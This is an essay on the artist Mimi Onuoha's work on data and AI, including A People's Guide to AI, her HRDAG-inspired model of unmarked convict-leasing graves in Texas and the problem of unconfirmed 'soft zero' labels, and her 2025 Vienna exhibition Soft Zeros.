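The Social Science Research Council's *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* describes bias as an algorithm's tendency to mistake or wrongly penalise a group on average, and calls it "a useful concept" for evaluating judgments that ought to be impartial. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong about lighter-skinned men at most 0.8 per cent of the time, and about darker-skinned women up to 34.7 per cent. A woman whom one of them misread could have blamed bad lighting,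 because she could not see the average from her own case. After the study came out, the companies reduced their programs' errors.

Onuoha is right that problems remain even when a face-recognition system is corrected to make equally few mistakes about everyone. The corrected system is also better at identifying people at a protest, and its error rate doesn't settle whether a city should buy it. But her argument about organising gives her a reason to want error rates measured for different groups, because publishing them is one of the few ways people can learn that a machine has been treating them as a group.

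### Teaching at NYU, Bennington and Olin

Sources give Onuoha different titles at NYU. Bennington College's *Mimi Onuoha*, a profile from about the end of 2017, describes her as an adjunct at ITP, the art and technology programme where she had studied. NYU Tisch's *ITP Faculty Member Written Up In The Nation Online* (2020) lists her as faculty at ITP and at IMA, its undergraduate counterpart. By February 2022 NYU Tisch was calling her a former visiting professor, while she uses "Assistant Professor" in *Bios & Images*. Most likely she started as an adjunct, became a visiting assistant professor around 2020, and left by early 2022. NYU ITP's *Mimi Onuoha* lists two courses, "Working with People and Data" and "Everything is Physical: The Art of Digital Mapping".

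Onuoha taught "Impossible Maps" and "A Philosophy of Data" as visiting faculty at Bennington College in Vermont in autumn 2017, according to the Studio for Creative Inquiry. She then spent a year at Olin, a small engineering college outside Boston. NYU Tisch's *ITP Alum Named Olin's Artist in Residence* (2018) gives her title there as "Creative-in-Reference" and her course as "Creative Approaches to Emerging Technologies". Olin College's *More than just "well-roundedness"* (2022) explains that the college chose the unusual title because artists in residence often work in isolation, and it wanted its three residents, each there for a year, to teach classes and mentor small groups.

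She told Hendren that she loves teaching mapping because making a map requires a decision. Nobody can flatten a globe without distorting something, so the mapmaker has to choose what to distort. For example, the Mercator projection keeps angles correct, which suits sailors, but makes Greenland look about as big as Africa, which is about fourteen times larger. The choice is technical, political and aesthetic, and other people then build on it. Her students tended to focus on what they knew how to do, but she wanted them to ask "what do you choose to do in this moment?"

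Hendren had noticed engineering students who read so many alarming headlines about AI that they decided not to build anything. Onuoha had seen this too and called it "almost like a purity problem". She agreed with the students that people will criticise whatever they build, but she wanted them to respond by building again and again, with different people, and changing course as they went. She also thought that criticising can be safer than building, because a critic stays outside.

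The comparison with maps makes this look easier than it is. A city doesn't need predictive policing the way a traveller needs a map, and people can't replace a system their police department has bought as easily as a traveller can switch projections. Onuoha allows for this, since she distinguishes the students' paralysis from refusal as particular groups have used it, and she and Nucera write that a company may have to ask whether its AI project should exist at all.

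### *A People's Guide to AI*

Onuoha met Diana Nucera, a community organiser from Detroit who makes music and art as Mother Cyborg, at a philanthropic conference on AI. According to Allied Media Projects' *Now Available*, the speakers kept saying that AI would affect everyone, and Nucera saw that "everyone" wasn't in the room. Close to 40 per cent of homes in Detroit had no internet access. Onuoha and Nucera spent six months on an 80-page booklet, with money from the Open Society Foundations, and Onuoha tested the material with community groups. They published the booklet in August 2018.

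Onuoha and Nucera take their method from popular education, a tradition in which people approach a subject through their own lives. They compare AI to salt, which is more interesting for what it does to other food than on its own. An algorithm is a series of steps for a task, such as making a sandwich. They work through the example of bubble sort, which orders a list by comparing neighbouring numbers and swapping any pair in the wrong order. One pass turns 7, 1, 40, 3, 5 into 1, 7, 3, 5, 40. The largest number is in place, and the computer starts again from the beginning.

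In the best exercise, you write an algorithm that gives five party invitations to the most fun and interesting people you know, using only public information such as posts, likes and follows. You rank your sources of data by importance and write out the steps. Then you consider whether your algorithm would invite you and which groups it would leave out. Anyone who tries this finds that the data doesn't measure "fun" directly, and that they have had to use something countable instead.

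To introduce machine learning, the booklet asks readers to guess what a woman called Dana will listen to next, first from one morning's songs and then from four days' worth. With four days, the pattern is fairly clear. Her third song is usually nineties alternative rock and her fourth has something Latin about it. The exercise teaches why programs need many examples and why they fail when habits change, but the booklet doesn't explain how a program finds the pattern beyond mentioning layers of "very complicated math".

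The history is the weakest part. Onuoha and Nucera date AI as a field of research to the early 1900s, about fifty years too early. They also confuse two books called *Ars Magna*, Ramon Llull's from around 1300, about combining ideas with rotating discs, and Girolamo Cardano's 1545 book on algebra. Their comparison of AI to a bulldozer, which takes money and special training to use, is also dated. Anyone with a phone can now use a chatbot, though training a leading model still takes a very large company.

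They object to films about conscious machines that serve or attack their makers, because such stories draw attention away from where AI is already in use. They take no position on whether future AI could be dangerous in that way. They wrote their own story to compete with the films. The reader wakes in 2084 after sixty years in a freezer, finds that machines do most of the work and everyone receives a monthly stipend, and has to fill in how society got there. Their hopeful examples from the present include prosthetic limbs that adjust to their wearers and a 2017 project that used machine learning to predict where the graves of Mexico's disappeared might lie. Onuoha soon started her own model of unmarked graves.

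The booklet grew into A People's Guide to Tech, an organisation run by Onuoha and Nucera that makes workshops and zines, which are small self-published booklets. MacArthur Foundation's *Demystifying AI to Shape Its Future* counts around 8,000 copies of the AI guide printed, downloaded or licensed. National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the US, put the material into its courses because nurses often don't know what data goes into the diagnostic tools they work with. MacArthur gave the organisation $300,000 in 2022, so its account is hardly neutral, and the number of copies doesn't show how much readers learned. The union's use of the guide is more persuasive evidence, since nurses had a use for it at work. "We are tired of fatalism," Onuoha told the foundation. In October 2022 she and Nucera worked on another guide, "Towards A Future of Tech", during a Rockefeller Foundation residency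 at Bellagio in Italy.

### AI and policy

The 2018 guide contains the most specific policy views published under Onuoha's name. She and Nucera want communities to have a say in algorithms that affect them disproportionately. They suggest that a fairer predictive-policing system might use data that residents collect and own, or that its makers might give up on predicting crime altogether. They also cite New York City's 2017 law on algorithmic transparency, though it only set up a task force to make recommendations.

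Her worry was broader in the Spike interview, which she gave before finishing her film about the Texas graves. She feared that people would gravitate towards what is easy to get, namely more data collection and AI applications, when they needed a way to think about questions that data can't answer. She said a model's view of the world is "one way of seeing", which helps with certain problems but cannot save people from all of them.

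When she spoke to Navaroli for Tech Policy Press in November 2025, she distinguished more explicitly between the jobs of artists and policymakers. She didn't expect an artist to draft reforms to Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, or bans on facial recognition and rules for algorithmic accountability. "But we do need those things," she said, and called it "deep and important work". She said the artist's job is to bear witness, which she described as facing reality without flinching and helping others to see it. She compared the two professions to an arm and a leg of the same body.

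Her endorsement is general. She didn't say whether a ban on facial recognition should cover the police, shops or everyone, and most arguments over such laws depend on those details. She also named as an inspiration the newly independent countries of the 1950s and 1960s, including Nigeria, where many of the people who thought deeply about government had been artists. Because "they switched", as she put it, their example doesn't fit well with the comparison to an arm and a leg.

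## The model of unmarked graves in Texas and the later exhibitions

In early 2018, builders working on a new school in Sugar Land, Texas, dug into an unmarked burial ground, where archaeologists later found 95 graves. Shafaieh's *The Collective Amnesia of Sugar Land* (2019) reports that the dead were aged from 14 to 70, all but one were male, and chains and bricks lay with them. He dates the burials to 1878–1911, while Onuoha gives 1879–1909. He describes all 95 as African American victims of convict leasing. History News Network's *A Different Kind of Unfree Labor Haunts a Houston Suburb* is more cautious, saying that archival records suggest most of the graves hold Black men who had worked under the system. One of them was Nathan Pope, who was 18.

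Under convict leasing, Southern states hired out prisoners, mostly Black, as forced labour after the US Civil War. The Thirteenth Amendment, ratified in 1865, ended slavery but made an exception for people convicted of a crime. As an article in The New York Review of Books explains, Texas legislators then passed laws that let the state prosecute Black people for offences such as vagrancy or failing to carry proof of employment. Planters, mine owners and railway builders leased the prisoners from the state.

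The state collected fees and no longer had to house its prisoners. The leaseholder got workers who couldn't leave or bargain. In a post for the Mozilla Foundation, Onuoha adds that in some states a leaseholder could work prisoners to death and replace them without penalty, so he had little reason to keep them alive.

The prisoners in Sugar Land produced sugar. The designer Hanna Kim told Shafaieh in an interview that the leases there ended by 1912 and that the Imperial Sugar Company then rebuilt the place as a company town, with 400 houses by 1917 and a school a year later. Onuoha grew up minutes from the graves and had never heard of them. She writes on her website that the question "how did no one know?" started the project.

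Reginald Moore, a former guard at a prison in Sugar Land, had long spoken publicly about the city's use of leased convicts, according to *Harris County Reform Work*, a page from TCJE, a Texas group that campaigns on criminal justice. Onuoha told Gilliams that others had dismissed people who talked about the grave but had to listen once the bones were found. There were also public hints of this history, since the streets Onuoha had played on were named after plantation owners.

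### The model of hidden graves in Mexico

Onuoha wanted to show that the Sugar Land grave was one case of a national pattern, and she already knew of a method. In 2017 she had written an article for Quartz about a model that HRDAG, a non-profit that uses statistics to study human rights abuses, had built with two Mexican partners. (Her Mozilla post gives the article's year as 2016, but HRDAG announced its first results in March 2017.) The model estimated which Mexican municipalities, roughly equivalent to counties, held hidden graves of people who had disappeared.

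Meltis, Ruiz and Ball (2017), in *New results for the identification of municipalities with clandestine graves in Mexico*, explain how it worked. They gave each municipality one of three values:

- 1 if the press had reported a hidden grave there
- 0 if the team judged, from what it knew of the place, that the chance of a grave was close to zero, which it did for 100 municipalities
- −1 for all the rest, where nobody had reported a grave but there might be one

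They then added geographic, social and violence data for each municipality and trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on the ones marked 1 or 0. Each tree sorts the municipalities step by step according to their characteristics, and the forest combines the trees' results into a probability. The team trained the model on a random half of the known cases and tested it on the other half, a thousand times for each year. Finally, it estimated a probability for every municipality marked −1. For 2015, the highest was 93 per cent, for Apatzingán in Michoacán.

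HRDAG's *Locating Hidden Graves in Mexico* (2017) reported no false positives and no false negatives. Onuoha's article, excerpted in HRDAG's *Machine learning is being used to uncover the mass graves*, called this "100% accuracy". The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because nobody had answers for the hard cases, which were marked −1. If the places marked 0 in the test were ones the team had picked because a grave there was so unlikely, the model only had to tell them from places with known graves.

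Better evidence came later in 2017, when the team received records from state prosecutors. These confirmed graves in several municipalities to which the model had already given a high probability, such as San Fernando in Tamaulipas. But the authors don't say how many high predictions remained unconfirmed. HRDAG's *Mexico* explains that finding graves in a high-probability municipality confirms the model, while finding none suggests that a more intensive search might turn one up. By that reasoning, only graves in a low-probability municipality could count against the model.

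Meltis and colleagues acknowledge another limit, that a municipality is far too large to dig up. To narrow the search, they wanted details such as terrain and the distance to roads. Citizen Evidence Lab's *The hunt for mass graves* (2020) describes a different approach, which used the distances between graves and the features around them to rule out more than 90 per cent of the land. That approach requires exact locations for enough known graves. The Mexican model is useful even without exact locations, because families of the disappeared can take its predictions to officials and journalists and argue for a search.

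### Looking for counties without graves

Onuoha began the American version in mid-2019 with Patrick Ball, HRDAG's director of research, and called it Ground Truth. In machine learning, "ground truth" means the known answers that people use to train and check a model, which in this project were graves.

Onuoha and Ball had no existing dataset to work from, so over 2020 and 2021 she and eighteen research assistants compiled one from archives, original documents, oral accounts and databases kept by communities and researchers. La Becque's *MIMI ỌNỤỌHA (NG)* describes it, in connection with her 2020 Eyebeam fellowship, as an original dataset on land and racial violence in the United States.

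The predictors, which Onuoha listed for Gilliams, were an area's demographics and historical population, its land and industry, census data and documented racial violence. The labels were "grave" and "no grave". She could get "grave" labels from counties with known graves. Getting "no grave" labels turned out to be the hardest part of the project, which she hadn't expected.

Onuoha telephoned many counties to ask whether they'd had convict leasing, because a county without it couldn't have a convict-leasing grave and could serve as a negative example for the model. A "yes" wouldn't have given her a positive example, since leaseholders may have used prisoners in a county without burying any there. But the people who said no might not have known, or might not have wanted to talk about it. She told Gilliams that their answers were becoming "another catalog of absence", much like her lists of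 missing datasets.

The Mexican team had settled this by judgement, and someone could do the same in Texas, for example by choosing western counties that had hardly any settlers in the 1880s. But the model might then learn little more than how to tell settled counties from empty ones, which a census table already shows. The most useful negative examples would be counties that had plantations and leased prisoners but have no unmarked graves, though the absence of graves is hardest to confirm there.

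### Soft zeros

Some statisticians call a recorded zero a "soft zero" if no one has confirmed it. If the person building a dataset records "no grave" for a county with no known grave, that entry is a soft zero.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of 100 counties have graves and researchers have documented graves in only 8 of them. The dataset then has 8 ones and 92 zeros, and 12 of the zeros are false. A model trained on it would estimate that 8 per cent of counties have graves, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

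Whether this ruins the model depends on why those 8 graves became known. For each county, the model estimates the true probability of a grave multiplied by the chance that someone would have documented it. If that chance is 40 per cent everywhere, a county with a true probability of 50 per cent gets an estimate of 20 per cent, and one with a true probability of 10 per cent gets 4 per cent. Both estimates are too low, but the first county still ranks above the second, so anyone who only wanted to know where to look first could still use the list.

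Now suppose that half of the counties have good archives and half have poor ones, and that graves are equally common in both.

| Invented figures | Good archives | Poor archives | All counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counties | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Counties with graves | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Graves documented | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| False zeros | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| True rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Rate the model learns | 14% | 2% | 8% |

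If the predictors identify which counties have good archives, as wealth or city size might, the model will rate those counties seven times as likely to have graves. People who follow its ratings will search the counties with the best records instead of those with most of the undiscovered graves. Testing the model on held-out counties won't expose the mistake, because the test answers come from the same archives.

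The −1 in the Mexican model was meant to avoid this by keeping unknown municipalities from counting as zeros. Onuoha's telephone calls had the same purpose. Neither method fully solves the problem in the last example, because the known graves still come disproportionately from places where somebody kept records or happened to dig. The Sugar Land grave, for instance, was found because the district needed a school.

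### What became of the model

In her Mozilla post, Onuoha wrote that the finished model would be "mathematically and computationally sound", but also that it contained "countless impossibilities", including digging for remains. She later told Gilliams that "the very failure of this project reveals the problem", and that she had always meant the model to be impossible, since it could give only the likelihood of graves and not their exact locations. In 2025 Ohio State University advertised her film about the project as the story of a "statistically sound but subjectively loaded" model. Briefly's *Using AI, Mimi Onuoha Reminds Us That We Don't Know*, an extract from an ARTnews profile, describes her as "displaying the results of her findings" in the film.

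A model can be computationally sound, in that the code does what it should, and still give wrong answers because its labels are wrong. "Statistically sound" is harder to accept, because statistical soundness includes whether the data can answer the question, and Onuoha's own account of the missing negatives suggests that her data couldn't.

Neither Onuoha nor HRDAG appears to have published results for the American model, which would settle the matter. HRDAG published its method, test results and the names of municipalities for Mexico, but there seems to be no code, accuracy figures or list of likely counties for the United States. HRDAG describes its work with Onuoha only as "a long-term project". The model's scope is also unclear. The Mozilla post is about the whole United States, while her website now refers to graves "across Texas". Texas has 254 counties, which gives a model few examples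 to learn from. Onuoha and Ball most likely got a model running in some form but never had labels good enough to make its predictions worth publishing.

Even good predictions would have been hard to confirm. The Mexican model gained credibility because people kept finding graves, but nobody is searching Texas for convict-leasing graves on a similar scale. Kim told Shafaieh that she planned to publish a database of convict-leasing camps around the country, a more modest project that might have been easier to check because readers could verify each entry. It would miss camps that left no documents, a gap Onuoha's model was meant to fill.

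Onuoha says the failure reveals the problem. It does show that people in county offices often can't or won't say whether their county used leased prisoners, but it doesn't show which. Someone who answers "no" may be hiding something, may never have been taught about it, or may work in an office that lost its files a century ago. Onuoha allows for both silence and ignorance, but she also says that in some places people "simply can't know", because knowing would conflict with who they believe themselves and their towns to be. This is a psychological claim, and a few phone calls are weak evidence for it.

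### *Ground Truths* and the Vienna exhibition

Onuoha turned the project into *Ground Truths* (2025), a film of just under sixteen minutes. She calls it docufiction, a mix of documentary and staged material. *Collective Forgetting*, Hugill's (2026) review for Berlin Art Link, describes Onuoha making phone calls, searching archives, training models and walking through dense forest with a shovel. The film presents the making of the model in seven steps. She learns the history and writes the code, the code breaks down over soft zeros, and then she breaks down too. She ends by accepting what she already knew, that for many people slavery ended only symbolically. In the forest she digs a hole and buries her research.

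The film was the centre of *Soft Zeros*, her solo exhibition at the Secession, an exhibition hall in Vienna, from 29 November 2025 to 22 February 2026. Her website gives the closing date as 2 February, which is probably a mistake. Jeanette Pacher curated the exhibition. The new works came out of two years of research, according to Secession Podcast's *Artists*, a conversation between Onuoha and Pacher recorded the day before the opening.

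The other new works were about denial and burial:

- *no one told me* is barrier tape strung through the rooms and printed with nine phrases, such as "it's not my history" and "get over it". It blocks the way to some areas and the view of other works.
- *we don't talk about that* is a room covered in artificial grass, walls included, with a mound that visitors can touch.
- *everything you bury will come back up again* is a pair of photographs of hands in soil with an old sugar sack and two hand-carved dice. Artdaily's *At the Secession, "Soft Zeros" uncovers the politics of what isn't recorded* (2025) explains that such dice were the only objects from the site that spoke of the dead as people rather than prisoners.

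Hugill called the film the "pièce de résistance" of the show and found it deeply emotional. She thought its story, though specific to Texas, applied anywhere. She wrote that a visitor who knew little about Onuoha could take the phrases on the tape as addressed to Austrians about their part in National Socialism. Her one complaint was that the grass-covered mound made its point with a "(perhaps too) heavy hand".

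The complaint seems fair. A visitor who knows about the graves will understand a mound under fake turf at once and have little left to discover. The tape is more interesting, because Onuoha herself could truthfully have said "no one told me" before 2018. She prints it next to "get over it", which puts her own ignorance in the same series as other people's hostility. This is uncomfortable, and a little unfair to a child who had no way of knowing.

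Hugill goes too far when she takes the film's phone calls as revealing an institutionalised cover-up. Onuoha did call many counties, but Ohio State describes the film as a "dramatized retelling", and a viewer can't easily tell which conversations are recordings and which are staged. Dramatization is a legitimate artistic choice, but it means the film can't substitute for the records and results that Onuoha hasn't published.

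The exhibition text, which Artdaily printed, extends the argument to language tools such as ChatGPT. It says that these tools reproduce the Western and English-language slant of their sources, and that they stabilise the status quo because companies train them to be helpful. The parallel with soft zeros is real, since a chatbot may have little information about things nobody wrote down. But training a system to be helpful doesn't by itself make it conservative, and the exhibition doesn't seem to have included any tests of chatbots.

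### Hair, cloth and spices in the cables

While she was working on the model, Onuoha also made works about the physical parts of the internet. In the video *These Networks In Our Skin*, four women with hidden faces cut open data cables, fill them with hair, dust and spices, and close them again. The idea comes from Igbo cosmology, in which the goddess Ala rules the land and everything buried in it, from crops to ancestors. In some areas, people who wanted her help built works of art called *mbari* for her. Onuoha reasons that underground cables also belong to Ala, and the same reasoning would presumably apply to the graves in Sugar Land.

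She showed the video in *Everything That Didn't Fit*, a solo exhibition at bitforms gallery in New York in February and March 2022, with a table of rewoven cables called *The Hair in the Cable*. The art historian Constanza Salazar, who reviewed the show for Momus, praised her for using humble materials where other artists rely on the spectacle of new technology. The show also included the filing cabinets and *This Land Is My Land* (2019), three maps of the United States marking slave territory in 1858, internment camps in 1944 and immigration detention centres in 2019. Salazar thought the maps revealed racist patterns across centuries. They put three systems of confinement side by side, but maps alone can't show that one led to another.

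A later installation, *The Cloth in the Cable*, uses 75 feet of cable. Onuoha usually invites someone from the place where she is exhibiting to add local cloth and materials, so the work changes from one venue to the next, and the spices scent the room. She told Gilliams that she wanted something warmer than the colour she calls "AI blue". (Her website dates both this and the video to 2023, but she showed the video in 2022 and other sources date the installation to that year.)

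Salazar concluded that the works reassure us that a different world is possible. The works are vague about what that world would be like. A cable full of hair carries no data, and a new mythology for the internet leaves open who would own the network and who would pay for it. The invitation to a local maker is more concrete, because with it Onuoha gives up some control over her work.

### Museums, awards and residencies

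The Whitney Museum in New York first acquired Onuoha's work in 2022. That December it put online a piece it had commissioned, *40% of Food in the US is Wasted*. As the viewer clicks, a grid fills with repeated clips from old films that promise ever larger harvests. The title uses the top of the US Department of Agriculture's estimate of 30 to 40 per cent.

The Victoria and Albert Museum in London showed the video and *The Cloth in the Cable* from February to August 2025, according to Onuoha's exhibition list. Its permanent collection also includes work by her.

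*What Is Missing Is Still There*, a survey of six years of her work, ran in Columbus, Ohio, from 22 August to 27 October 2025, at the Wexner Center for the Arts, at the Columbus Museum of Art, around the Ohio State University campus and on street advertising kiosks. The university's *Mimi Ọnụọha seems to be everywhere* calls the visit perfectly timed, because the university had just announced a programme to make its students fluent in AI. Kris Paulsen, the art historian who helped to organise the survey, said the works "remind us to slow down" and consider who might be harmed. On 9 October Onuoha discussed *Ground Truths* at the Wexner Center with Simone Browne, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin.

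Much of her funding in this period came from foundations. Creative Capital, which funds artists' projects, gave her its 2022 award for Ground Truth, though its page for the project now shows the Vienna exhibition instead. Her 2024 fellowship from United States Artists was not tied to a project, and the organisation's *USA Fellows* describes the award as $50,000 that the artist can spend on anything. She was a visiting fellow at Cornell Tech in New York from March 2024 to March 2025, and by February 2025 the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts, listed her as an artist-in-residence.

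The latest event on her website is a salon at the Museum of Modern Art in New York on 20 January 2026. No news of the Texas model seems to have appeared since the Vienna exhibition closed.
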